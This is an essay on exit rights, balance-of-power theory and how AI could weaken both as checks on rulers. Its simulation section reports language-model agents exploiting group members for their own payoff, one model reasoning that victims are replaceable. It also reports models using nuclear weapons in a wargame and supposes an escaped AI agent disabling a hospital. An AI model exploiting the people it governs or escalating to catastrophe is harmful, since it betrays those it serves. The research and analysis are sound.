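People living under a very capable system may never follow its reasoning, but they can usually tell when it treats them badly, and some of them can leave. A right to leave lets people escape bad treatment. It may also protect those who stay, because a ruler who expects to lose taxes, workers or fees when people leave has a reason to treat people well. If so, the threat of leaving could restrain a ruler without a trial or an organised boycott.

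### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, applied this distinction to the state, starting with societies without one. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, as Claude Lévi-Strauss described them in 1944, families would leave a chief who was too demanding, kept too many women for himself or could not find food when it was scarce, and join a band they thought was better run. Because families could leave, the chief had good reason to behave even without a court above him.

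Charles Tiebout, who later helped to define polycentric cities, turned a similar idea into an economic model in 1956. Households in his model choose among many towns, each with its own taxes and services. A town with high taxes and bad schools loses residents. The players who moved to the sanctioning group in Gürerk's experiment made a similar choice. But Tiebout had to assume that people know what every town offers, can move freely and have plenty of towns to choose from. He also assumed that nothing one town does affects another, so his model excludes cases like the small group preparing a mass-casualty attack.

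People can also check those in power by moving their wealth abroad. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send their fortunes abroad without leaving a trace. He thought kings had to govern more wisely than they might have intended because they could no longer seize those fortunes at will. Hirschman was less impressed by modern capital flight, because the rich can move their money abroad when a government plans to tax their privileges or share the gains from growth more evenly, and perhaps stop the reform. Exit gives influence to anyone who can leave, whether or not they have a just complaint.

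Departures can also weaken the people who stay. More than a million Germans left for the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany, found that emigration one standard deviation higher in that period is associated with a later Nazi vote share 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. A correlation across some eighty years is weak evidence of cause, but it fits the worry that some places lost the people who would have argued for democracy. Emigration may also have helped those who stayed. Hirschman suggested that it removed many socialists and revolutionaries from nineteenth-century Europe, which may have made governments more willing to extend the vote.

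*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article about Hirschman's legacy, predicts that leaders will respond to discontent when members can leave cheaply or cannot leave at all. It predicts less response when leaving is possible but costly, probably because the members who would complain most effectively are often the first to go. The prediction about members who cannot leave is unlikely to hold in a closed community whose leaders can punish anyone who complains.

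A ruler who badly wants to keep people may block their exit instead of treating them better. In the late 1950s about 15 of every 1,000 people were leaving Ireland each year, the highest rate in a century. In 1958 the government adopted an economic plan to create jobs and keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman could not say how much of this was due to the plan and how much to a weaker British economy. East Germany was losing people to West Germany in the same years, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to stop them from leaving.

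Hirschman noticed the same two possibilities in much older societies. Where fertile land is plentiful, people can leave a bad chief, and a state may never form. But other writers have used the same abundance to explain slavery, since a lord whose workers could easily find their own land has more reason to hold them by force. Hirschman also noted that the stateless peoples of the forests proved no match for centralised societies that did not let their members leave. A plural order that relies on exit would need some way to defend itself against rulers who don't allow it.

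### From free movement to a world order

The last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* proposes a world organised around the freedom to leave. It begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like by imagining it, and everyone in your world can do the same. Your world lasts only if nobody in it would rather live in another. You couldn't keep slaves, because they would imagine a world without you and move there. You also couldn't give people much less than they add to your world, because other worlds would attract them by offering more.

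Real people can't imagine worlds into existence, so Nozick replaces the worlds with communities that people can found, join or leave. He would let a community hold all property in common or ban certain books, because anyone who objects can live elsewhere, but he would not allow a state to do either. He calls this arrangement the framework for utopia.

Nozick saw that competition among real communities would work less well. They affect their neighbours, it takes effort to find out what life in them is like, and some will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore wanted a central authority, the minimal state, to stop communities from invading one another and to enforce each person's right to leave. In his framework, exit restrains the communities but not the state that protects the right to leave them.

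*Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004), a blog post about a book by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, describes his thought experiment of a huge archipelago with more good islands than anyone needs and quick, cheap travel between them. Anyone who dislikes every existing society can settle an empty island. If people stay on an oppressive island under those conditions, Otsuka suggests, respect for their choices may require us to accept that society as legitimate. The example mostly shows how much has to be true before staying counts as consent, and he isn't using it to defend any actual regime. On Earth, states claim nearly all the habitable land, so a person who leaves one needs permission to enter another.

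The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further than Nozick and removes the central authority. His 2003 book *The Liberal Archipelago* describes a good society as a collection of communities that no single authority creates or controls. Baccarini and Perhat explain in *Living According to Conscience* that each community is sovereign on its own territory and may enforce its own view of how to live. A dissenter's protection is the freedom to leave, which for Kukathas means only that nobody may force her to stay. This is probably the closest that political philosophy comes to a polycentric order with exit rights and almost no harm floor.

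### The people least able to leave

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that women in strongly patriarchal groups often have the most reason to use a right to leave and the least ability to use it. Such groups may give girls less schooling, marry them off young and bring them up to put their families first. A twenty-year-old woman with two children and no qualifications may be legally free to leave but have nowhere to live if she does.

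Upbringing can make leaving almost unthinkable even for someone who has a choice. *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, a blog post on Okin's work, describes a 17-year-old who admitted that a decision by her parents had "messed up" her plans and left her "tormented". When a teacher suggested that she might resist, she bristled and said that her religion told her to think of her parents first. An embassy offering her a free ticket out would not have helped. Okin thought a liberal society should tolerate a group's discrimination against women only if the women had realistic rights of exit, meaning that they were free to leave and build another life.

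Okin also argued that people who can't leave have less influence while they stay. If a community's young men can find work in the city but its young women can't, the elders have to listen to the men. The threat of exit may then produce reforms that suit the people who already had the best alternatives.

Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that accommodating minority cultures can conflict with freeing women, and he rejects the view of some of her critics that the conflict is superficial. But he thinks toleration should win, and he does not base this on special rights for groups, which he rejects. He opened the lecture with a passage from Chinua Achebe's novel *Things Fall Apart*, in which villagers hear that white men have set up a court to protect converts to their religion and have hanged a man. Such a court can protect people who break with their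 community and also begin foreign rule over everyone in it.

His other defence answers the legal philosopher Leslie Green, who had warned that a society that ignores minorities within minorities could become a "mosaic of tyrannies". According to *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), a review of *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas points to the state's long record of failed interventions. Australian governments, for instance, took Aboriginal children from their families for decades in the name of welfare. He also thinks scattered tyrannies are less dangerous than a single power strong enough to suppress them all, which might itself become a tyranny. Parekh adds in *Varied Moral World* that a community under outside pressure may panic and close ranks, which would make life harder for its dissenters.

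This is a strong argument against giving one enforcer the power to enter every community, but a much weaker answer to the woman with two children, whose situation it does not change. Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's concern for freedom of conscience but conclude that people need the capability to leave as well as the absence of coercion. The reviewer would accept some regulation where exit is impractical, for example when parents refuse medical care for a child. Both positions require someone to supply schooling, money or protection. A plural order could divide that work among many parties, but declaring everyone free to leave would not be enough.

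### How large a group can exit discipline?

Okin was concerned with whether people can leave, but a ruler may not care if they do. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models when a ruler would care. In the model, members join a group to share a fixed cost, such as the upkeep of a monitoring system. One member, the centre, makes the decisions. It can exploit the others for its own gain, and they may leave in response.

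The model has seven quantities:

- *m* is the number of members, including the centre;
- κ is the fixed cost of running the group for one round, which the members share equally;
- ℓ is what each member except the centre loses per round by giving up control;
- *d* is what the centre takes per round from each member it exploits;
- *L* is the number of rounds for which members are locked in before they can leave;
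- δ is the probability that the game continues after each round;
- α is the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves at the next opportunity.

People join only if sharing the cost, κ, saves them at least ℓ. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ at 1 and ℓ at 0.6. Each member saves 0.5 per round in a group of two and about 0.67 in a group of three, so a group needs at least three members.

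The maximum depends on how much the centre would lose if one member left. Its share of the cost would rise from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), an increase of κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)). This is about 0.17 per round in a group of three, but about 0.001 in a group of 30, which the centre would hardly notice. Sharing costs among many members makes a large group attractive to join, but it also makes each member easier to replace or do without.

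By exploiting one member for the *L* rounds of lock-in, the centre can expect to gain *d*(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). If the member then leaves for good and nobody takes her place, the centre pays a larger share of the cost in every later round. Weighted by the chance that she leaves and that the game lasts that long, this loss is worth αδ^L/(1 − δ) times κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)). The centre has no reason to exploit her if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

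*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (*d*(1 − δ^L)).

With *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99, *L* = 5 and α = 1, the right-hand side is about 48.5. A group of seven satisfies the condition, since 7 × 6 = 42, but a group of eight does not, since 8 × 7 = 56. In either group, the centre gains about 1.96 by exploiting one member. If she leaves, it loses about 2.26 in the group of seven but only 1.70 in the group of eight.

Groups of three to seven are therefore viable, in the sense that agents gain by joining and the threat of exit can deter the centre from abusing its power. If 30 agents all want to belong to such a group, they need at least five centres. Under a single centre, the group would be too large for any one member's departure to matter. This argument for polycentric order holds even if tastes are the same everywhere.

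The result depends on how easily people can leave. If exploitation leads to departure only a quarter of the time (α = 0.25), the maximum group size falls from seven to four, and 30 agents need at least eight centres. If α is zero, leaving cannot check power in a group of any size. Longer lock-in also lowers the maximum. With α at 1, it falls from 16 when members can leave after every round to three when they have to wait 20 rounds.

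The formula also sharpens Okin's objection. Suppose that in a group of seven, the men always leave when the centre exploits them, but the women manage to leave only a quarter of the time. The centre loses more than it gains by exploiting a man, but it still gains 1.96 by exploiting a woman and loses an average of only 0.57. Even in a small group, the centre has an incentive to treat the men well and exploit the women.

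The limit of seven applies only when each member acts alone. Members who leave together can discipline the centre of a much larger group. With the same numbers, a centre over 30 members would lose more than it gained by exploiting one of them if 12 left in response. But 11 of those 12 would be giving up, for someone else's sake, an arrangement that benefits them, so second-order free-riding is again a problem. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that collective exit, reputation, audits and legal penalties could all keep larger groups accountable.

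Some evidence suggests that monitoring affects the size of the groups people form. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which members of Chilean fisheries often formed one group containing everyone when monitoring was cheap. In decentralised settings without monitoring, they formed many more groups of much smaller size.

### Language models in charge of groups

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had language-model agents play the game. Each simulation had 30 agents, all run by GPT-6 Luna, and lasted for 20 epochs of five rounds. Agents could change groups only between epochs. In half the simulations, one randomly chosen agent began as the centre of a group of all 30. In the other half, every agent began alone and could volunteer to become a centre. The simulations formed five matched pairs, with 200 epochs in total.

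The rules made exit unusually reliable, because every exploited member found out and had to leave at the end of the epoch. She could not rejoin that centre immediately, but before each new decision there was a one-in-two chance that the option would return.

An epoch counted as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. Of the 200 epochs, 117 met this definition, including at least eight in every simulation. No simulation settled into a stable arrangement. Agents crowded into larger groups to save money, the centres exploited them, the victims left, and new groups formed. Some groups reached 14 members, twice the theoretical maximum.

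| | Began with one centre | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Exploitation rate after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Other members' share of the gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

The exploitation rate is the share of rounds that members other than centres spent being exploited. The gains are how much more agents earned than they would have by living alone and paying the full cost themselves. When the simulations began with one centre, the centres took more than the total gains, so the other members would have been better off as a group had they never joined anyone. The starting point seems to have mattered long after the first epoch. If that held outside the game, it would be a reason to divide power among AI systems from the start instead of hoping that people will leave a dominant one later.

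The researchers also showed the same situations to GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, and asked what it would do. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead. But in 1,988 decisions about exploitation, Sol chose to exploit someone new 41.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. The difference was larger in groups above the theoretical maximum, where the rates were 44 per cent for Sol and 28 per cent for Luna.

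Sol and Luna also explained their choices differently. In the 440 cases where only Sol chose to exploit, a program that sorted the text into themes gave most of the weight in Sol's explanations to the idea that other members would stay or newcomers would replace those who left. Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher costs that departures would bring. A model's stated reasons may not have caused its choice, but Sol's were sensible, because exit is a poor deterrent if a ruler can always find someone else to exploit. The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, whereas the simulations allowed newcomers and even let former victims return.

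Five random seeds are too few to support precise estimates, and the researchers present their figures as descriptive. Sol answered questions about situations Luna had created and never took part in a simulation, so a society of Sol agents might have developed differently. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own payoff and described exploitation neutrally as "alternative treatment". An AI system trained to serve the people it governs might behave much better. The game has no violence, no families and no cost of moving, so it leaves out most of what keeps people in bad places. Forced exit makes the high rate of exploitation more worrying, since real victims often stay.

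### Who keeps the door open

The model treats α as fixed, but a real ruler can lower it by hiding what he is doing, confiscating passports or building a wall. Exit therefore restrains him only if somebody else can stop him from blocking it. In a liberal state, the government does this. According to *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022), the exit-right approach leaves the decision to each member and involves the state only when a group prevents people from leaving. A polycentric order has no such state, and creating one would establish the sovereign that the order was meant to avoid.

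The same problem arises in mild cases. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that people can't take the history they have built up with one company's AI system to a competitor. She wants them to be able to move it as they would a phone number, and writes that a person who cannot leave is "a subject". But a company that profits from keeping its users has little reason to make leaving easy. Phone companies in many countries let customers keep their numbers because regulators required it.

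Even without a common ruler, several independent parties can sometimes make it possible for people to leave. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans crossed it to reach West Germany, which already regarded them as citizens. Hungary set aside a treaty with East Germany to let them through, though it could not be certain how Moscow would react. Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that the flight and the growing protests at home together brought down the regime. For most of East Germany's history, people had experienced leaving and protesting as alternatives. The case is encouraging, but the escape route depended on Hungary opening its border and the Soviet Union not sending troops.

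A closed community is harder to open when its neighbours are less helpful. Having many parties should help most with finding somewhere to go, because a refugee needs only one country to admit her. If ten countries each had a one-in-five chance of admitting her, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 89 per cent. But countries often refuse for the same reasons and see each other refuse. At the Évian conference in 1938, delegates from 32 countries discussed Jewish refugees from Nazi Germany, and almost none of the countries agreed to take many more.

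Outsiders can also spread information fairly cheaply by radio, smuggled phones or perhaps AI systems that speak every dialect. The listener takes most of the risk. If the leaders find a forbidden phone in her house, they may punish her whole family, and the sender may never find out.

Getting someone out is the most dangerous part, and rescuers gain little from it. Relatives who have already left have a motive but few resources. Smugglers will help for money, but they may abandon or sell the people who pay them. A neighbouring government could escort people out, but it would risk its soldiers for strangers. Rescuers would also have to get past the walls that protect the community from attack.

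North Korea shows how leaving can fail as a check on power. The government guards its borders and punishes the families of people who flee. Most of those who get out cross into China, which sends back many of those it catches. South Korea offers citizenship to North Koreans who reach it, but only about 34,000 have done so, out of a North Korean population of roughly 26 million. These departures have not made the government treat those who remain noticeably better. North Korea also has nuclear weapons, so a neighbour that tried to open the border by force might lose a city.

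AI could make the threat of leaving a weaker check on rulers, even where people are free to go. A ruler who needs farmers, clerks and soldiers loses their work when they leave. If machines do all that work, he loses almost nothing. He would then have less reason to hold people captive for their labour, but he might still do it out of faith, pride or fear of what they would tell the outside world.

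## How rival powers stop one of them from taking over

A ruler whose machines do all the work may not mind if people leave, but in a balance of power he still has to worry about the other rulers.

Suppose three parties hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the world's power, and any party or coalition with more than half can defeat the rest. No party can win alone, and any two can stop the third. The party with 25 per cent therefore matters as much as the party with 40, because either can form a majority by joining one other party.

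### Which states survive

A coalition strong enough to stop a would-be ruler is also strong enough to destroy a peaceful neighbour. If there are three parties, the two largest could attack the smallest and divide its resources. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, explain why this might not happen. They assume that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Once the smallest party is gone, the larger of the remaining two can conquer the other unless each holds exactly half of all resources. The weaker attacker therefore has good reason not to eliminate the smallest party.

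The smallest party can also protect itself by giving 10 points to the largest, which makes the shares 50, 35 and 15. The two smaller parties can no longer defeat the largest, but together they can still hold it to a draw. This unequal division is stable because neither of them will help the largest party gain another point, which would give it a majority.

In a 1989 book, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose call a system stable when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. In the basic version of their model, a state can secure its survival if it is "essential", meaning it could turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose the party with 25 per cent splits into one with 20 and one with 5. The party with 20 is still essential, since it can join the party with 35 to make 55, but the party with 5 can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The others can divide it up without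 making any of themselves less safe, if they agree on the shares, and none of them has a selfish reason to defend it.

The model assumes that everyone knows the shares and that coalitions form in time. Quincy Wright, whom Niou and colleagues quote, wrote in 1942 that the balance of power is supposed to keep every state convinced that an aggressor would meet "an invincible combination of the others". States have often attacked anyway, and sometimes they had good reason to think they could succeed.

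### How often balancing has worked

In 2007 William Wohlforth and eight colleagues tested balance-of-power theory outside modern Europe, which had supplied most of its evidence. They studied eight international systems from more than 2,000 years of history, including the ancient Middle East, Greece, India, China and the Americas before and after Columbus. They concluded that the cases contradict any theory that international systems tend towards balance. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all overcame their rivals.

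Threatened states sometimes failed to stop a conqueror partly because of second-order free-riding, with each hoping that another would do the fighting. States were also often unsure who the main threat was until it was too late, and some conquerors governed what they took well enough that each conquest made the next one easier. AI could make this last advantage much larger, because a conqueror that could copy loyal AI officials would not have to train new ones.

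Qin's rivals repeatedly formed alliances against it. Qin broke up these alliances by bribing ministers and making separate deals, often with distant states while it attacked nearby ones. Between 230 and 221 BCE, it conquered the six remaining major states one after another. Qi, the last to fall, had stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered the other five.

Balancing worked better in Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany (twice), but each time it took a major war. The coalitions also tended to need help from a power at the edge of Europe or outside it, such as Britain or the United States. In a contest for control of the whole world, there would be no such outsider.

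*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory do not fit the evidence, though a weak version might. Balancing seems to be a common but unreliable response to a would-be ruler.

### When one party grows faster

AI adds a problem that ancient states rarely faced at this speed. Return to the shares of 40, 35 and 25, and suppose that the largest party doubles its power every 4 months while the other two double theirs every 6. After *t* months, the largest has 40 × 2^(*t*/4) and the others together have 60 × 2^(*t*/6). The two amounts are equal when

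2^(*t*/12) = 60/40 = 1.5,

which gives *t* = 12 × log₂ 1.5, or about seven months. After that, the largest party can defeat the other two combined. It has 57 per cent of all power after a year and 73 per cent after two.

No party in this example has attacked another, and the slower ones quadrupled their own power in the first year, so their governments could report that everything is going well. If they take three months to agree that the gap is dangerous and four more to agree on a response, they will be ready to act just as they lose the ability to win.

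Even if the fastest party began with only 20 per cent, it would pass half after two years. But a small change in growth rates helps considerably. If the other two could double every 5 months by pooling their research, they would have nearly a year instead of seven months. This form of balancing requires no threats, though the partners would have to trust each other with their best work.

### Why the declining side may attack first

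Parties that are falling behind may decide to fight while they still can. James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational leaders go to war when both sides could avoid its destruction by agreeing on the likely result instead. One of his answers was that they may be unable to make a promise that both will keep. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that such commitment problems, often caused by large and rapid shifts in power, explain several kinds of war.

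Suppose two states dispute land that yields 10 a year. They value each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's, so the land is worth 100 in total. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the land. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 20 per cent and stays there.

The rising state can give up at most the whole 10 this year. From next year it needs to concede only what the declining state could then gain by fighting, which is 20 − 10 = 10, or 9 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 19 to the declining state, so it attacks. Both states would do better if the rising state promised the declining state 55 of the 100 and kept its word. The rising state would then have 45, compared with 30 after a war. But both know today that the rising state would gain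 by breaking the promise next year.

The speed of the change matters more than its direction. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 60 to 58 per cent, waiting could be worth 10 + 0.9 × 48 = 53.2, and the two states could settle.

An even division of power does not guarantee peace either. Powell (1996) modelled states that bargain over the status quo until they settle or one gives up on bargaining and fights. War was least likely when the existing division of benefits matched what each side could expect to win by force. A division of benefits that once matched the balance of power may therefore be dangerous if AI has changed who would win a war.

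One possible solution is for the rising party to commit itself to restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might do this if it led in AI. One option is automatic degradation, in which an attack by the United States would lock or destroy some of its own valuable assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. The United States could try to evade this by training new AI systems without the mechanism. Under the proposal, detecting such systems would also trigger the penalty, but this still depends on someone being able to detect them. Each side also has a reason to propose conditions that it secretly knows how to get around. Simpler limits, such as a lock that stops a weapon from working outside a given area, may be harder to cheat and easier to agree on.

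In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests giving American AI systems a rule that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block the creation of any AI without this rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a limit. He also finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind a country once it dominates all the others, since nobody could then punish it for breaking it.

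### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear powers live with rivals they do not trust because each can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this and explains why an AI race is different. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the strike. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

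(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 122. At 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 9,100. Submarines that survive a first strike keep the chance of success (π) low, which makes it safe to wait. In the model's AI race, waiting offers no such protection. The first country to build an AI that matches human abilities generally, and to keep control of it, dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser is ruined as well.

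In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore move the threat to an earlier stage. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would answer a rival's bid for superintelligence with espionage and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. The authors think rivals would behave roughly like this anyway, and want states to make this more predictable by agreeing on the steps, keeping data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify what happens inside them.

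Critics have attacked nearly every part of the theory. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear line, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. AI progress is gradual, so a country could enlarge its training runs in small steps without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated AI research would be a usable line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down.

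A line is useless if nobody can see when a rival crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal underestimates this difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that any plan to enforce limits by attacking data centres assumes outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress in time. If automated research could produce superintelligence within weeks, there might be no such stage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections expect this process to take months or years. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to attack a data centre.

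RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman object that a country loses its project whether it stops to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged. If the two losses are about equal, the threat gives it no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still push a rival towards less risky methods, force it to spend heavily on protection and reveal how determined it is. Their answer is a reasonable case for using sabotage to delay a rival, but a weaker case for using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

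*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if governments made AI projects very hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should oppose the strongest computer security for AI companies, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and have milder options than bombing. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal models, and a stolen model could help a small group prepare a mass-casualty attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research on protecting American AI, adds that publicly naming AI facilities as strategic assets could reveal to an adversary what is valuable and vulnerable.

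Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built ASI. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it succeeded, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25 per cent that all three would happen. The figures are guesses, and he notes that they are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the proposal as an example of hype about military AI.

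Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison shows that states do sabotage projects they fear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If China sabotaged an American AI project, it would be attacking a country that has thousands of them.

Letting AI systems manage such a crisis would be worse still. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Two copies of Claude, both with a record of carrying out their threats, used nuclear weapons against each other on the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, used nuclear weapons on the sixth turn, though their game lasted 40 turns. These results come from a simulation with older models, but they contradict the assumption that believable threats make rivals cautious enough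 to keep the peace.

### The United States and China begin to talk

The two governments have since taken a small step towards the communication the proposal calls for. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, also includes a channel for reporting AI incidents.

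Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that humans should take part in any military decision an AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

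If an AI agent escaped from an American company and shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick warning might keep China from mistaking the accident for an attack. The US and China plan to set up a channel for such warnings. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to pass on.

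None of this stops either country from taking over. The announced terms include no inspections and no limit on automated AI research. The United States still restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and each side has reason to fear what the other will do with a large lead. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026, in Ukrainian). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

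### Forcing technology to spread

Talks and threats are ways to restrain a party that has already pulled ahead. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Vitalik Buterin argues for preventing that lead in the first place. He worries about concentrated power in business and government, and about mobs, and wants a world in which none of the three can dominate.

Large organisations have always had some advantages over small ones. If an organisation with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, its lead keeps growing. Buterin thinks this growth used to be limited because big organisations wasted effort on internal conflict and poor communication, and because their knowledge leaked out as employees changed jobs and competitors copied their products.

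He argues that both limits have weakened. Automation lets a few people run an operation that once needed thousands, so size causes less waste. And although ideas still spread quickly, control of the technology does not. A century ago, someone who bought a machine could take it apart and learn to build another. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't see how it works, change it or keep it if the company withdraws it.

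Buterin's remedy is to force technology to spread. Governments already do this in small ways, as when the European Union required phone makers to use a common charging port. He also suggests a tax that rises with how much of a product's technology its maker keeps to itself, and falls to zero for makers that share everything. He supports "adversarial interoperability", which means building products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, such as an alternative app for a social network.

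In the example of unequal growth, the shares would stay at 40, 35 and 25 indefinitely if enough of the leader's knowledge diffused for the other two to double every 4 months as well. Diffusion would also reduce the fear behind the commitment problem, because nobody would expect to fall far behind. But the leader has strong reasons to resist, and a government that hosts the leading company may prefer to protect it. A tax in one country also would not affect a secret government project in another.

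AI systems that spread to rival powers can also spread to people who would use them to kill. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that small groups could cause a catastrophe more easily if systems with expert skill in hacking or virology proliferate. They also argue that such systems often help attackers more than defenders, since a hospital may take months to fix a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a day. If each holder of a dangerous system had a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 0.5 per cent with five holders and 63 per cent with a thousand.

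Five strong parties could check one another, so a balance of power doesn't need a thousand. Most technology also has little to do with pathogens. Governments could therefore spread the general abilities that make a party strong and restrict the few that make mass murder easy, if the two can be separated in AI systems. Buterin instead relies on defensive technology to make a world with many powerful parties safe.

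### Whom the balance protects

Diffusion might keep several parties strong, but many people would still belong to none of them. Poland shows what can happen to those people.

In 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its gains alarmed Austria. Frederick the Great of Prussia helped arrange a settlement in which Russia, Austria and Prussia all took land from Poland. Poland, which had become what Niou and colleagues call inessential, lost almost a third of its territory. None of the three powers gained a decisive advantage over the others, and they avoided a war among themselves.

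The Poles tried to recover by signing an alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopting a constitution in 1791 that removed some of the causes of their weakness, including a rule that let a single member of parliament block its decisions. Russia invaded the next year. Prussia refused to help its ally and then joined Russia in a second partition in 1793. After a third partition in 1795, no independent Polish state existed until 1918, although the balance among the three powers lasted for generations.

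*Balance of Power*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the doctrine received its classic statements when rulers who could use war to enrich themselves largely controlled foreign policy. But later powers also sacrificed weaker people to keep rivals apart, so the age alone doesn't explain the harm. In 1884 and 1885 they accepted Leopold II of Belgium's claim to the Congo, partly because each preferred a minor king to a serious competitor. His regime's forced labour, and the violence and disease that came with it, probably killed millions. The arrangement helped to prevent a European war but gave the people of the Congo no minimum protection from harm.

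A closed community can expect much the same if it lies within a major power's sphere of influence. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States condemned the invasion but would not risk a nuclear war over it. Balancing may even make a violator useful to one side. If a community that imprisons its members also hosts data centres for one bloc, that bloc will care far more about keeping the community loyal than about getting it to let people leave.

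However, rivalry has sometimes helped the weak. In 1952 the American government urged the Supreme Court to rule against racial segregation in schools, partly because the Soviet Union was using segregation for propaganda. Powers that compete for allies have a reason to expose each other's abuses and occasionally to correct their own. This depends on an audience whose opinion matters to them, and AI could shrink that audience.

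### Humans among stronger AIs

If AI systems become much more powerful than people, humanity could end up in Poland's position. A balance among the AIs would then keep any one of them from ruling the others, but it would not protect people.

Humans might still matter if they could tip a contest between AI systems. Suppose two AIs hold 48 and 47 per cent of all power and humans hold 5. Neither AI has a majority, but humans can give one to either, so both have reason to seek their support. If three AIs instead hold 40, 35 and 20 per cent, the humans' 5 per cent makes no difference, because it is too small to give any single AI a majority and any two AIs can form one together.

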